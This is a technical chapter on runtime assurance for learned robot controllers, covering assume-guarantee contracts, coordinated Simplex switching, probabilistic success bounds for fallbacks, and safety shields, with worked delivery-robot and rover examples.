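A robot usually runs several controllers at once. On the delivery robot, a planner might choose the next destination, a navigation controller steer towards it, and a motor controller turn the wheels. Each can have its own learned policy, monitor and backup controller. But some of the most important properties, such as "the battery never runs out" or "every parcel arrives by five o'clock", depend on all three.

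### Why separate fallbacks are not enough

Suppose the planner's fallback sends the robot to its charger when the battery falls to 15%, which is enough for the direct route. The navigation controller has a separate fallback that prevents collisions. When the planner's fallback activates, the learned navigation policy takes a long detour through an empty corridor, and the battery runs out on the way. Both fallbacks worked as designed. The navigation monitor did not switch to its fallback because the robot never came near an obstacle.

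In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands that could make it skip a checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or use up its fuel budget. They ran each safeguard 108 times. The car completed 44% of its missions both without a safeguard and with a Simplex fallback that protected only against dangerous driving. The fallback detected none of the mission faults.

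In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) give each component its own fallback and connect the fallbacks through contracts. They explain that a single Simplex system around the whole machine becomes unmanageable because engineers need a recoverable set of the entire machine for every combination of learned and backup controllers. With *n* components there are 2ⁿ combinations, so ten components give 1,024.

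### Contracts between components

A subtask contract covers one stage of a job from start to finish, whereas Phan and colleagues use contracts for components that run throughout the job and apply them to one update period at a time. Each contract lists the component's inputs and outputs, an assumption about what it receives, and a guarantee about what it delivers. If a property is true at the start and every period preserves it, it stays true throughout the job.

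Engineers combine these *assume-guarantee contracts* with a proof rule. The notation ⟨*p*⟩ *M* [*s*] ⟨*q*⟩ means that if *p* is true when component *M* begins an update period of length *s*, then *q* is true until the period ends. The symbol ∥ means that two components run together. The rule has two premises and a conclusion:

- ⟨*p*⟩ *M*₁ [*s*₁] ⟨*q*⟩
- ⟨true⟩ *M*₂ [*s*₂] ⟨*p*⟩
- Therefore ⟨true⟩ (*M*₁ ∥ *M*₂) [*s*₁] ⟨*q*⟩

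In words, *M*₁ guarantees *q* as long as *p* holds, and *M*₂ guarantees *p* unconditionally, so together they guarantee *q* unconditionally. For the delivery robot, *q* could be "the battery never runs out" and *p* could be "the drive to the charger never uses more than 10% of the battery". The planner can guarantee *q* if *p* holds, and the navigation controller has to ensure *p*.

The rule lets engineers design the planner's fallback without knowing anything about navigation except its contract. Each component switches to its backup when its learned controller might violate the component's own guarantee within the next period. Because every component might switch at once, the backup controllers must also satisfy the system's safety properties when they all run together.

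*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper about software agents built on language models, proposes a similar chain with three layers. Each layer has a monitor, a guardrail, a fallback policy and a contract, and each layer's guarantee must imply the next layer's assumption.

Contracts also help find the component responsible for a failure. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives an example with three components, in which the third combines the outputs of the other two and produces a final output that is too high. The first component's output is within its guaranteed limit of 2. The second component breaks its contract, because its input is within the assumed range but its output is 7, above the guaranteed maximum of 3. The third component is not at fault, because its contract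 assumes an input of at most 5.

### When one switch forces another

The main example in the Component-Based Simplex Architecture is a simulated Quickbot, a small wheeled rover. It must visit a list of targets without hitting an obstacle or running out of power. It has no map, so it learns where obstacles and power stations are only when its sensors detect them. A planner picks the next target every 0.2 seconds, and a navigation component sets the speed and turn rate every 0.1 seconds. A third component controls the wheels.

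When the battery is low, the planner's backup sends the rover back to the last power station it passed. The navigation component's backup then retraces the path the rover took from there. Without a map, this is the only route known to be free of fixed obstacles, and the energy used on the outward drive is also known.

To make the rover retrace its path, Phan and colleagues calculate the speed and turn rate that bring it closest to the next recorded position. This method reproduces the path exactly if there are no errors, and keeps the deviation bounded if there are. They also considered two other methods. If the rover replayed the recorded speeds with the turns reversed, small errors would add up. Turning to face each recorded position and driving straight to it corrects errors, but it uses more energy and cuts corners, so the rover might hit something.

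The navigation contract requires an economical return only while the planner's backup is in control. While the planner is pursuing targets, the learned navigation controller may take any route that avoids collisions. When the planner switches to its backup, the requirement takes effect at once, and only the navigation backup can meet it. Navigation therefore has to switch too, even if its own monitor has detected no problem. Phan and colleagues call this *coordinated switching* and implement it with a direct signal from the planner's decision logic to the navigation component's.

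With coordinated switching, the delivery robot would not have run out of power on its way to the charger, because the planner's order would also have activated a navigation backup that takes the direct route.

### How the rover keeps enough energy to return

The rover's switching rule follows from the two contracts. The planner guarantees that the battery level *B* always exceeds the energy needed to return to the last power station. It assumes that driving back under its backup uses at most (1 + *ε*) times *FE*, the energy the rover has used since that station. The navigation contract guarantees this bound, and *ε* allows for errors in retracing the path.

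Suppose the planner lets the learned controllers continue for one more period. In the worst case, the rover then needs energy for four things:

1. driving further away for one period, *E*ₘₚ;
2. turning round, *E*₁₈₀;
3. driving back over that last stretch, *BE*ₘₚ;
4. retracing the rest of the path, (1 + *ε*)*FE*.

The planner must therefore switch to its backup when

*B* ≤ *E*ₘₚ + *E*₁₈₀ + *BE*ₘₚ + (1 + *ε*)*FE*

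In the simulation, a full battery holds 100 units, and the constants are *E*ₘₚ = 2.032, *E*₁₈₀ = 1.524 and *BE*ₘₚ = 2.032. Phan and colleagues assume no errors, so *ε* = 0 and the rule becomes *B* ≤ 5.588 + *FE*.

In the published run, the rover switched at a battery level of 29.07 and arrived at the power station with 0.07 left. It had used 29.00 units on the way. If the turn took 1.524, the drive back took 27.476, and so did the outward drive. These figures allow a reconstruction of the last two checks, assuming that the rover used the maximum of 2.032 units between them:

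| | Last check before the switch | Switch, 0.2 s later |
|---|---|---|
| Battery level *B* | 31.102 | 29.070 |
| Energy used since the station, *FE* | 25.444 | 27.476 |
| Switching threshold, 5.588 + *FE* | 31.032 | 33.064 |
| Decision | Continue | Return |

At the earlier check, the battery was 0.07 above the threshold, so the rover was allowed to continue. Driving on lowered the battery and raised the threshold by the same amount, so by the next check the battery was almost 4 units below the threshold. The two allowances of 2.032 cover exactly this overshoot, so the rover still had enough energy to turn round and drive back, plus the 0.07 it had to spare at the earlier check.

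Most returns should leave the rover with more energy. According to the published power formula, driving straight at top speed uses about 1.48 units per period, so the rover would reach the station with at least 1.1 units left. If the simulation followed the formula exactly, the rover must have been turning sharply just before the switch.

The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption of no errors. In this run, the rover would have stopped short of the station if the drive back had used 0.3% more energy than the drive out. The power formula also depends only on wheel speed. Driving back uphill could use far more energy than driving down, so the designer would need a much larger *ε*. With *ε* = 0.05, the threshold at the point of the switch would have been about 1.4 units higher.

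Timing also matters, but Phan and colleagues assume that components take negligible time to run and receive each other's signals instantly. At full power, the rover uses 0.07 units in about 7 milliseconds, so a brief delay in the navigation component's switch could have stranded it. Desai and colleagues' drones crashed for a similar reason.

The rover can also satisfy the energy guarantee without ever finishing its mission. If it leaves a station with a full battery, it has to turn back after using about 47 units, enough to drive roughly 5 m in a straight line. If the next target is 6 m away and there is no station in between, the rover will keep driving out, returning and recharging forever without reaching the target.

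### Visiting every target by a deadline

The second case study requires the rover to visit all its targets by a deadline, which Phan and colleagues call *mission completion*. This is a bounded liveness property, and it is close to a progress condition because the decision logic has to judge whether the rover is visiting targets quickly enough.

The learned planner may add intermediate stops to improve the route, but it may also choose a route that takes too long. The learned navigation controller may waste time on a good route. The planner's backup sends the rover to the remaining targets in order. The navigation backup finds a collision-free path on a map and uses only two movements, turning on the spot and driving straight at a constant speed. This makes it easy to calculate an upper limit on the travel time. For example, a path with 3 m of driving at 0.3 m/s and two one-second turns takes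 12 seconds.

Neither component could meet the deadline alone, because the navigation component does not have the list of targets and the planner does not drive the rover. So the navigation contract guarantees that, while the planner's backup is in control, no trip will take longer than its calculated limit. The planner adds up these limits for the remaining targets.

Let *δ* be the time between the planner's checks and *R* the time remaining until the deadline. At each check, the planner finds every position that the rover could reach before the next check. It then calculates *W*, the longest time that the backup controllers could need to visit all the remaining targets from any of these positions. The learned controllers may stay in control while

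*W* < *R* − *δ*

The planner switches to its backup, and navigation switches with it, as soon as *W* ≥ *R* − *δ*. (The paper introduces the first inequality as the switching condition, but it is the condition for staying with the learned controllers.)

The rule works because the learned controllers can waste at most one period, *δ*, before the planner checks again. At that next check, *R* − *δ* will remain, so if *W* < *R* − *δ*, the backup controllers can still finish on time from wherever the rover is then.

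This argument also requires that the backup controllers be able to meet the deadline from the beginning, before the learned controllers have acted. The delivery robot's drive to the desk doesn't meet this requirement, because its backup controller drives at 0.3 m/s and needs 133 seconds to cover 40 m, while the contract allows only 120. In the earlier example, the backup finished on time only because the learned policy had already covered half the distance at a higher speed.

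With a limit of 140 seconds, the guarantee becomes possible. Suppose the learned policy drives 20 m in 50 seconds and then stops in an empty corridor. The planner checks once a second, and between checks the robot could reverse by at most 0.5 m. The backup would then have 20.5 m to drive, so *W* is 68.3 seconds. At 70 seconds, *R* − *δ* is 69 seconds, so the learned policy stays in control. At 71 seconds, it falls to 68 seconds, below *W*, and the backup controller takes over. The backup drives the remaining 20 m in 66.7 seconds and arrives at 137.7 seconds.

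The time-to-go check uses the robot's top speed, whereas this rule uses the longest time the backup could take, so it switches while the backup can still finish. But the deadline then has to be long enough for the slower controller. The delivery robot normally takes 100 seconds, but the deadline in its contract must be at least about 135 seconds.

Phan and colleagues state mission completion as a theorem and outline its proof, but they report no experiment. They assume that

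- the rover has a map of every target and obstacle;
- the obstacles do not move;
- the battery lasts for the whole mission.

An unmapped cart in the corridor violates the first assumption, and a closing door violates the second. Either could make the backup take longer than its calculated limit. An office robot would need either enough spare time for plausible detours or a deadline guarantee that applies only while the map is correct.

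The third assumption separates the deadline from the energy guarantee. The planner's backup sends the rover to a power station in the energy case study and to the next target in the deadline case study. A rover that is low on power and short of time cannot do both, and the case studies do not show how to combine the guarantees. A designer could give the energy rule priority and include the longest possible recharging trip in *W*, but this would require an even looser deadline.

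Tsai and Hariri provide some experimental evidence but no comparable proof. Their monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects any command that would make the mission infeasible. This raised the success rate from 44% to 73%. In a smaller test with a learned driving policy, the rate rose from 28% to 75%. A monitor that checked only the current state detected faults in 41% of runs but left the success rate at 44%, because by then it was often too late to recover.

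The car completed 52% of its missions when the monitor predicted one step ahead and 72% when it predicted four. Phan and colleagues' rule needs to predict only one period of the learned controllers' behaviour, because the backup's time limit covers the rest of the mission. Tsai and Hariri's fallback follows the lane and slows down, but has no calculated limit on how long it takes to complete the mission. The fallback had already intervened in all 30 missions that still failed, so better detection alone would probably not have prevented most of these failures.

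### What SOTER's composition theorem covers

The SOTER framework also builds large systems from protected components, which it calls modules. Its composition theorem states that if every module satisfies its own safety property, and no two modules share a controller or an output, the whole system satisfies all the properties. Modules may still read each other's outputs.

Separate outputs keep each module's proof valid when engineers add other modules. Suppose Desai and colleagues prove that a drone's motion module follows its plan closely whatever messages it receives. Adding a planner restricts those messages to the ones the planner sends, so the proof still holds. If the planner could also send commands directly to the motors, the motion module would no longer have sole control of them, and the proof would fail.

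Desai and colleagues used three modules on their drone. The first ensures that planned routes avoid obstacles, the second that the drone follows its route closely, and the third that the drone lands before its battery runs out. The first two together ensure that the drone avoids obstacles, and neither has to switch when the other does.

The theorem combines properties that the modules already guarantee by themselves. Unlike the assume-guarantee rule, it does not use one module's guarantee as another's assumption. It therefore does not cover the rover's energy guarantee, which the planner cannot meet unless navigation switches as well.

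Even the drone's battery module comes close to this limit. When the charge is low, the module's backup sends a landing plan to the motion module, which may still be running its unverified controller. If that controller wastes energy, the charge reserved for landing may not be enough. The battery guarantee needs either a reserve large enough for any descent the motion module permits or a rule that makes the motion module switch to its own backup too.

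Desai and colleagues acknowledge that when one module switches, another may have to switch too. They left coordinated switching to future work because it complicates the architecture, and preferred to have each component secure its own guarantees. SOTER's approach is simpler for properties that engineers can divide among components, since they don't have to prove anything about combinations of switches. But for a shared battery or a deadline, they have to analyse how the components depend on each other.

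One component's mistakes can also mislead another even when their outputs are separate. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) represent a self-driving car's software as a graph, with an arrow wherever one function can inherit another's faults. Their verified safety layer uses the learned system's lane detection when it checks for obstacles that the learned obstacle detector has missed. They allow this because neither detector depends on the other's output. If an action would violate safety limits, the safety layer sends those limits back to the learned system and overrides it only if the revised action is still unsafe.

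### Contracts for layers and teams

*Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (Takayama, Iovine and colleagues, 2026) examines which guarantees one component can provide alone when a slow planner sends targets to a fast controller. The controller can keep the machine safe regardless of what the planner sends, even if the planner freezes and repeats its last target, but reaching the goal requires both components. The planner must also wait between targets for at least as long as the controller needs to settle. If settling takes three seconds and a new target arrives every second, the machine may never get close enough to any target for the planner's predictions to hold.

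A fallback can itself break this arrangement. If a safety filter overrides the motor commands, the machine no longer moves as the planner's model predicts, and the planner's proof no longer applies. Takayama and colleagues therefore adjust the target before it reaches the fast controller instead of overriding the motor commands. They tested the design in simulations of an energy store that combines a battery with a supercapacitor. They guarantee that the system eventually gets close to its goal, but not by any particular deadline.

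In the rover's contracts, the planner relies on navigation but not the reverse. Robots in a team often need to rely on each other's promises, which can make the argument circular. For example, two robots might each promise to keep a doorway clear as long as the other does. If both enter at once, these promises do not prevent a collision.

In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) avoid this problem by checking all the promises together before deployment. They compute the largest set of states from which the agents can keep every promise, whichever permitted actions they choose. If the starting state is in this set, the contract is valid. Each agent then receives its own list of permitted actions and needs no central controller.

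In one simulated task, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The runner must always have a way back. Without a contract, it must assume the others could walk away at any moment, so it can never enter. The contract requires the other two to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, which makes the crossing safe.

The safety proof requires every agent to keep to its permitted actions for the whole run, and the team may change contracts only between runs. If one agent's motor fails and it rolls off its plate, the runner's permission to enter depends on a guarantee that no longer holds. Recovery would require a second contract that the remaining agents can satisfy from wherever they are, and a rule that switches all of them to it before the door closes.

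## Success probability of a chain of subtasks with fallbacks

The delivery robot finishes its job only if all four subtasks succeed in turn. If every policy meets a contract with *p* = 0.95, the job succeeds with probability at least 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. This bound no longer holds once a policy breaks its contract. A fallback can restore it if the policy, monitor and backup controller together achieve what the contract required of the policy alone.

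### The fallback as part of the component

A subtask contract leaves the controller's design open. Neary and colleagues define a policy as any rule that maps the history of observations and actions to the next action. A learned policy with a monitor and a backup controller fits this definition, since the monitor's alarms depend only on that history. In *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Neary, Ellis and colleagues also allow a subtask policy to combine reinforcement learning with conventional planning and control, as long as it meets its specification.

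The guarantee for the whole job then follows directly from the guarantees for the subtasks. Suppose the pick-up succeeds with probability at least *p*₁. Every state in its exit set is also in the entry set for the drive, so the drive then succeeds with probability at least *p*₂. The probability that the whole chain succeeds is therefore at least the product of the subtask bounds, and this argument doesn't depend on how each controller works. The subtasks don't have to be independent, because *p*₂ holds from every entry state, including those the robot reaches only after a difficult pick-up. However, the state has to include everything that affects the next subtask, such as damage to the gripper.

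In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary separate the contract from the *component* that fulfils it, the agents and their policies. A component must reach the required success probability and select the next subtask as the contract prescribes. These requirements apply to each subtask separately, so components that satisfy their own contracts also satisfy the combined contract.

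Klukas and Neary's policies depend only on the current state. If a fallback keeps control after an alarm, the state must therefore include a flag that records the switch. If a rule depends on the deadline, the state must also include a clock. The assignment of agents must be feasible too. In their simulated maze, a chess knight cannot hold down two pressure plates at once. Likewise, a second robot can back up a stuck delivery only if no other subtask needs it at that moment.

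The policy and the backup share one time limit. If the designer gives the backup 60 seconds on top of a 120-second limit, the job may succeed as often as before, but four such subtasks can take 12 minutes instead of 8.

A less precise backup can still work when the exit set is stricter than the next subtask requires. On Neary and colleagues' ground robot, a subtask must end within 1.0 m and 0.4 radians of its target position and heading, but the next one may start within 3.0 m and 0.5 radians. A backup that stops 2 m away with the right heading breaks the contract, but the next policy can still start from there. Only the last subtask has no such margin, because it has to reach the destination.

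### A guarantee that needs no trust in the policy

An engineer can prove that the combination meets its contract by reasoning only about the backup controller. Let *b*(*s*, *t*) be the probability that the backup finishes the subtask if it takes over in state *s* with *t* seconds left. The switching rule is:

> The learned policy may take an action only if *b*, evaluated with the time remaining after the action, is at least *p* in every state the action could lead to. Otherwise, the backup controller takes control until the subtask ends.

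If *b* is also at least *p* in every entry state at the start, the subtask succeeds with probability at least *p*, whatever the policy does. This is because the subtask has already succeeded if the policy reaches the exit set by itself. If the backup takes over instead, it starts from an entry state or from a state that a permitted action led to, and from either it finishes with probability at least *p*. The policy cannot run out of time, because *b* is zero outside the exit set once no time remains, so the rule rejects any action that could use up the last seconds without finishing.

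Suppose *p* is 0.95 and the policy's next action is to squeeze past a cart. The robot will probably get through, but it could end up wedged where the backup finishes only 60% of the time. The rule rejects the action, and the backup takes over while its chance of finishing is still at least 95%.

With *p* = 1, this is the same idea as Phan and colleagues' deadline rule for the rover. The probabilistic version also covers backups that sometimes fail.

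### Why an average is not enough

Requiring *b* to be at least *p* on average over the possible next states is not sufficient, because the policy can take the same risk repeatedly. Suppose an action leaves the robot in a perfect position 95% of the time and permanently stuck 5% of the time. The average is 0.95, so the action passes the check. If the robot doesn't get stuck, the policy may take the same action again. After 20 such actions, the probability that the robot has avoided getting stuck is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, although every action passed.

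*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for systems where the probabilities of each action's possible next states are known. It shows that common shields, which limit the added risk of each action separately, do not limit the total risk. Whether an action is acceptable can depend on the risks the policy has already taken.

One solution is to track the risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a safety level to the state, and the agent chooses the level for each possible next state along with its action. In the gambling example, the required success probability starts at 0.95. The robot may take the first gamble if the requirement becomes 1 in the perfect position and 0 in the hopeless one, because the average is still 0.95. From the perfect position it must then succeed with certainty, so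 it may not take the second gamble.

Such accounting permits more than the rule that checks every next state, but it can't permit every safe policy. Heck and colleagues prove this with an example in which the failure probability may be at most 0.5. The system moves to one of two states with equal probability. Each state has a safe action and an action that always ends in failure. A policy may take the failing action in either state, but not in both. A shield's decision depends only on the state that occurs, so its designer has to decide beforehand where to allow the risk.

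The same problem arises if the backup returns control to the policy. Suppose the backup has a 95% chance of finishing when it takes over, and after a few seconds this chance is equally likely to have risen to 100% or fallen to 90%. If the policy regains control when the chance is 100% and lowers it to 95% again, the overall probability of finishing is only 92.5%. The rule therefore lets the backup keep control.

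Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, train a neural network on simulated runs of the backup policy to estimate a version of *b* without a deadline. The training target is 1 for states that complete the task, 0 for states that violate a constraint, and otherwise the network's own estimate for the next state.

They test this on a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop 6 m without falling while random disturbances change its velocity. The main policy favours speed and was trained without disturbances, while the backup policy is more cautious and was trained with them. The backup takes over when its average predicted chance of success at the next state falls below 99%. The table gives average success rates over 11 repetitions of 100 runs.

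| Largest disturbance | Main policy alone | With the backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m/s | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| 0.15 m/s, as in the network's training | 90.8% | 97.2% |
| 0.20 m/s | 83.1% | 91.0% |

At the middle level, the fallback prevented more than two-thirds of the failures but fell short of 99%. Fontanari and colleagues believe the shortfall arises because the main policy reaches states unlike those in the training data. Using an average may also contribute, since it allows repeated small gambles.

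### The backup's own success rate as a ceiling

A guaranteed success probability that holds for every policy cannot exceed that of the backup controller running alone from the start. This is because one possible policy sends the same commands as the backup, and under that policy the subtask succeeds exactly as often as it would under the backup alone, no matter when the switch happens.

This can make the guarantee weak. If the backup completes 90% of each subtask's runs from the worst entry state, a chain of four subtasks has a guaranteed success probability of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, well below the 0.81 that follows from the policies' own contracts. The delivery robot's slow backup cannot cover 40 m in 120 seconds, so the robot's guarantee from the shelf is zero. The designer has to relax the deadline, improve the backup or rely on evidence about the learned policy.

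*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) proves a similar result for tasks without a deadline. The method compares the learned policy's estimate of future reward with the best value recorded during the run. The policy may act if the estimate has improved by at least a fixed amount. Otherwise, it may act only at random, with a probability that shrinks over time. The estimate has an upper limit, so it can improve by that amount only a finite number of times. The random exceptions also eventually stop, after which the backup stays in control.

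If the backup reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − *ε* from every state, so does the combination of the learned policy and the backup. This assumes that the policy cannot cause irreparable damage. The assumption fails for a delivery robot that can fall down a staircase, because no backup can finish the delivery after the fall.

### An estimate from measured rates

For many backups, nobody can calculate *b*, but designers can estimate the combination's success probability from four rates measured in tests. Here, *p* is the policy's actual success rate, which may differ from the contract's minimum.

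- *p*: the share of runs the policy would complete alone;
- *d*: the share of its failures that the monitor detects in time;
- *q*: the probability that the backup finishes the subtask after a switch;
- *f*: the share of otherwise successful runs with a false alarm.

The subtask can succeed in three ways. The policy may finish without a false alarm, with probability *p*(1 − *f*). The monitor may raise a false alarm and the backup finish anyway, with probability *pfq*. Or the policy may be heading for failure, the monitor detect this and the backup finish, with probability (1 − *p*)*dq*. Adding these gives

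*p* + (1 − *p*)*dq* − *pf*(1 − *q*)

The middle term is the share of runs that the fallback rescues, and the last is the share it spoils.

The next table applies the formula to invented but plausible rates. Unless the table gives other values, *d* = *q* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.02. The figures for four subtasks assume that all four have the same rates and independent outcomes.

| Case | One subtask, policy alone | One subtask, with fallback | Four subtasks, policies alone | Four subtasks, with fallbacks |
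|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy works as promised | 0.95 | 0.989 | 0.81 | 0.955 |
| Policy has deteriorated | 0.70 | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| Backup only stops the robot (*q* = 0) | 0.95 | 0.931 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Weak backup, many false alarms (*q* = 0.5, *f* = 0.2) | 0.95 | 0.878 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The fallback helps most when the policy has deteriorated, but 0.942 is still slightly below the 0.95 the contract requires. With these detection and backup rates, the policy and fallback together meet the contract only if the policy's own success rate is at least about 0.745.

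A backup that only stops the robot lowers the chance of finishing the job, because every false alarm ends a run that would have succeeded. It may still be necessary for safety. With a weak backup, whether the fallback is worthwhile depends on the false-alarm rate *f*. For example, if the learned policy succeeds with probability *p* = 0.95, the monitor detects a failure with probability *d* = 0.9, and the backup succeeds with probability *q* = 0.5, the fallback spoils more runs than it rescues once *f* exceeds about 4.7%.

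In a chain of four subtasks, a fallback for the weakest one can provide about two-thirds of the benefit of fallbacks for all four. If one policy's success probability has fallen to 0.70 and the other three remain at 0.95, the job succeeds with probability 0.60. A fallback for the weak subtask raises this to 0.81, and fallbacks for all four raise it to 0.91.

A fallback can also be an alternative to changing the plan. In one of Neary and colleagues' labyrinth experiments, the policy for a room with lava had to succeed with probability 0.97 but reached only 0.88 after using its whole training budget. The system then chose a longer route without lava. With *d* = *q* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.02, a fallback would have raised 0.88 to about 0.975, enough for the shorter route. But the monitor would have had to detect 90% of the failures before the agent touched the lava, which is much harder than detecting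 a stall.

### RoboMonitor's 40 packing runs

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports the counts needed to apply this formula to a real robot. Its monitor is a vision-language model that uses camera images to identify the task phase, detect failures and determine whether the task is complete. Each check takes about 0.2 seconds. A separate program uses the results to start predefined recovery behaviours.

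On the real robot, one arm picks up a reel and hands it to the other, which places it in a container. The simulated robot sorts tools and small parts.

| | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 40 | 40 |
| Failure events | 18 | 12 |
| Failures detected | 15 | 11 |
| Failures recovered | 13 | 11 |
| False recovery triggers | 0 | 0 |
| Runs completed | 35 | 39 |

If no run had more than one failure, 22 of the 40 real runs had none, so *p* = 0.55. The other rates are *d* = 15/18, *q* = 13/15 and *f* = 0. The formula gives 0.55 + 0.45 × 15/18 × 13/15 = 0.875, which is exactly 35 of 40 runs. For the simulation, it gives 0.70 + 0.30 × 11/12 = 0.975, or 39 of 40.

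Ajith and colleagues do not state how many failures each run had. The totals are consistent with at most one failure per run, because three undetected failures and two unsuccessful recoveries would account for the five incomplete runs on the real robot. But a run could also have had two failures and recovered from both, in which case *p* would be higher than 0.55.

This agreement only confirms the arithmetic, because the rates come from the same runs as the result. A proper test would measure the rates in one set of runs and use them to predict the success rate in another. It would also include runs without the monitor, since 0.55 is an inference about what would have happened without recovery.

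The estimates are also quite uncertain because they come from only 40 runs. Completing 35 of 40 runs is compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from about 74% to 95%. There were no false alarms in 22 failure-free runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 13%. A rate that high would lower the completion rate by only about one percentage point, because recovery usually works. If the backup only stopped the robot, the same false-alarm rate would lower the completion rate by about seven points.

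### What breaks the calculation

The measured-rate formula estimates the success probability of typical runs, but the contract requires success from every entry state. Klukas and Neary warn that success rates from trial runs are not certified lower bounds, and suggest quantifying the uncertainty with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a measured average. If a component succeeds in 99% of 300 independent trials, the inequality gives a lower bound of about 92% on its true average success rate, with 95% confidence. An exact binomial calculation gives about 97%, but neither bound applies to the worst entry state.

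The rates can also contain errors that more trials of the same kind would not reveal. The next table shows how four such errors, with invented sizes, affect the deteriorated policy with *p* = 0.70.

| Error | One subtask | Four subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| After a real failure, the backup finishes 60% of the time, not 90% | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Half of the correct alarms come too late | 0.82 | 0.45 |
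| 10% of the backup's finishes miss the next entry set | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 20% of the policy's failures also disable the backup | 0.89 | 0.64 |

In service, a backup takes over mostly when something has gone wrong, perhaps with the robot wedged against a cart or the parcel slipping from its gripper. Engineers should therefore measure its success probability *q* from the states in which the monitor raises alarms, rather than by switching to the backup at random moments during normal runs. They should measure *q* separately for correct and false alarms.

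A monitor can detect a stall correctly but too late for the fallback to work. For example, the schedule alarm can leave the delivery robot's slow backup too little time to reach the desk. A detection rate measured on recorded videos without regard to the deadline counts these late detections as successes, so it is too high for estimating the chain's success probability.

A backup may put the parcel down safely but leave the arm extended, so the next policy starts from a state its contract does not cover. Changing the contract to allow this affects the neighbouring subtasks. When Neary and colleagues relaxed the required headings at the start and end of one subtask on their ground robot, they also had to retrain the policies before and after it.

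If a blinded sensor disables both the policy and the backup, the average *q* from other failures is too optimistic. Dependence between subtasks can also make the product of their success rates too low or too high. Suppose a dirty camera makes every subtask fail on one day in twenty and nothing fails on other days. Each subtask and the whole job succeed 95% of the time, but multiplying the four subtask rates gives about 81%, which is too low. If a hurried pick-up often leaves the parcel loose, success in that subtask makes the next more likely to fail, and the product may be too high.

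A change in the surroundings can alter all four rates at once. When Neary and colleagues moved a barricade into their robot's path, the simulated success rate of one subtask fell to zero, and further training did not improve it. If the monitor and backup still worked as before, with *d* = *q* = 0.9, that subtask would succeed 81% of the time. But a backup that followed the same path would meet the same barricade, so *q* would also be zero.

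The new route went around the other side of the building, and the new combination of policies succeeded in five consecutive trials in a detailed simulator. On the real robot, one policy never turned the robot to the required heading, probably because the simulator did not model loose gravel accurately. A backup tested only in that simulator could have had an excellent measured *q* and still failed at the same turn.

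## Enforcing progress when there is no deadline

Suppose the delivery robot must keep returning to its charging station for as long as it is in service, with no limit on the time between visits. This is a liveness property, so a switching rule that waits for a violation will never switch. Looking ahead doesn't help either. As Phan and colleagues explain, a Simplex decision module looks only one update period ahead, and a property without a time limit cannot fail within one period. Their rover avoids the problem because its mission has a deadline. A progress monitor could raise an alarm whenever the robot stops getting closer to the charger, but the robot often has to drive away from the charger to deliver parcels.

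### What safety shields do

A *shield* checks every action a policy chooses and replaces only the unacceptable ones. It may override one action and let the policy choose the next, whereas after a Simplex switch the backup controller usually stays in control for a while.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield by turning a safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment into a game on a graph. The agent picks an action, the environment picks the outcome, and the agent loses if the system ever reaches an unsafe state. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the agent can always avoid losing, whatever the environment does. The shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the system in this region.

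One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The inflow can reach 2 litres per second, and the valve has to stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. If the policy opened the valve at 95 litres, 6 more litres could flow in before the valve could close again, and the tank would overflow. The shield therefore stops the policy from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

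Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a system with such a shield never violates the safety requirement as long as its environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if an environment that fits the model could then cause a violation whatever the policy did.

Neither result makes the policy do anything useful. Standing beside the desk is safe and keeps the charger within reach, so a safety shield permits it at every step. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a safety shield can be enough if the policy sometimes explores at random. The shield keeps the robot out of states from which it could never reach the charger, such as a flat battery in the corridor, and random exploration eventually takes it to the charger. If the policy can't be assumed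 to explore this way, the shield has to force particular actions, and it is hard to say when. Sending the robot to the charger now may be unnecessary, because the policy might have gone there a minute later.

### How STARs puts pressure on the policy

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) addresses the timing problem with Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields (STARs), which make a neglected move slightly more likely each time the policy passes it over. The policy must sample its actions from a probability distribution, as many policies trained by reinforcement learning do. Engineers can adapt any other policy by giving every action a small probability.

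Like a safety shield, the method starts with a game on a graph, but the agent wins only if it visits the charger infinitely often. The graph must contain every state and possible move. It does not need the rewards or the exact probabilities of outcomes.

The next step is to solve the game. An ordinary solution prescribes a move for each state, which would leave the learned policy nothing to decide. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, compute a *strategy template* instead. It contains only restrictions, and any strategy that respects them wins the game:

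- The agent must never take an *unsafe move*.
- The agent must eventually stop taking a *co-live move*.
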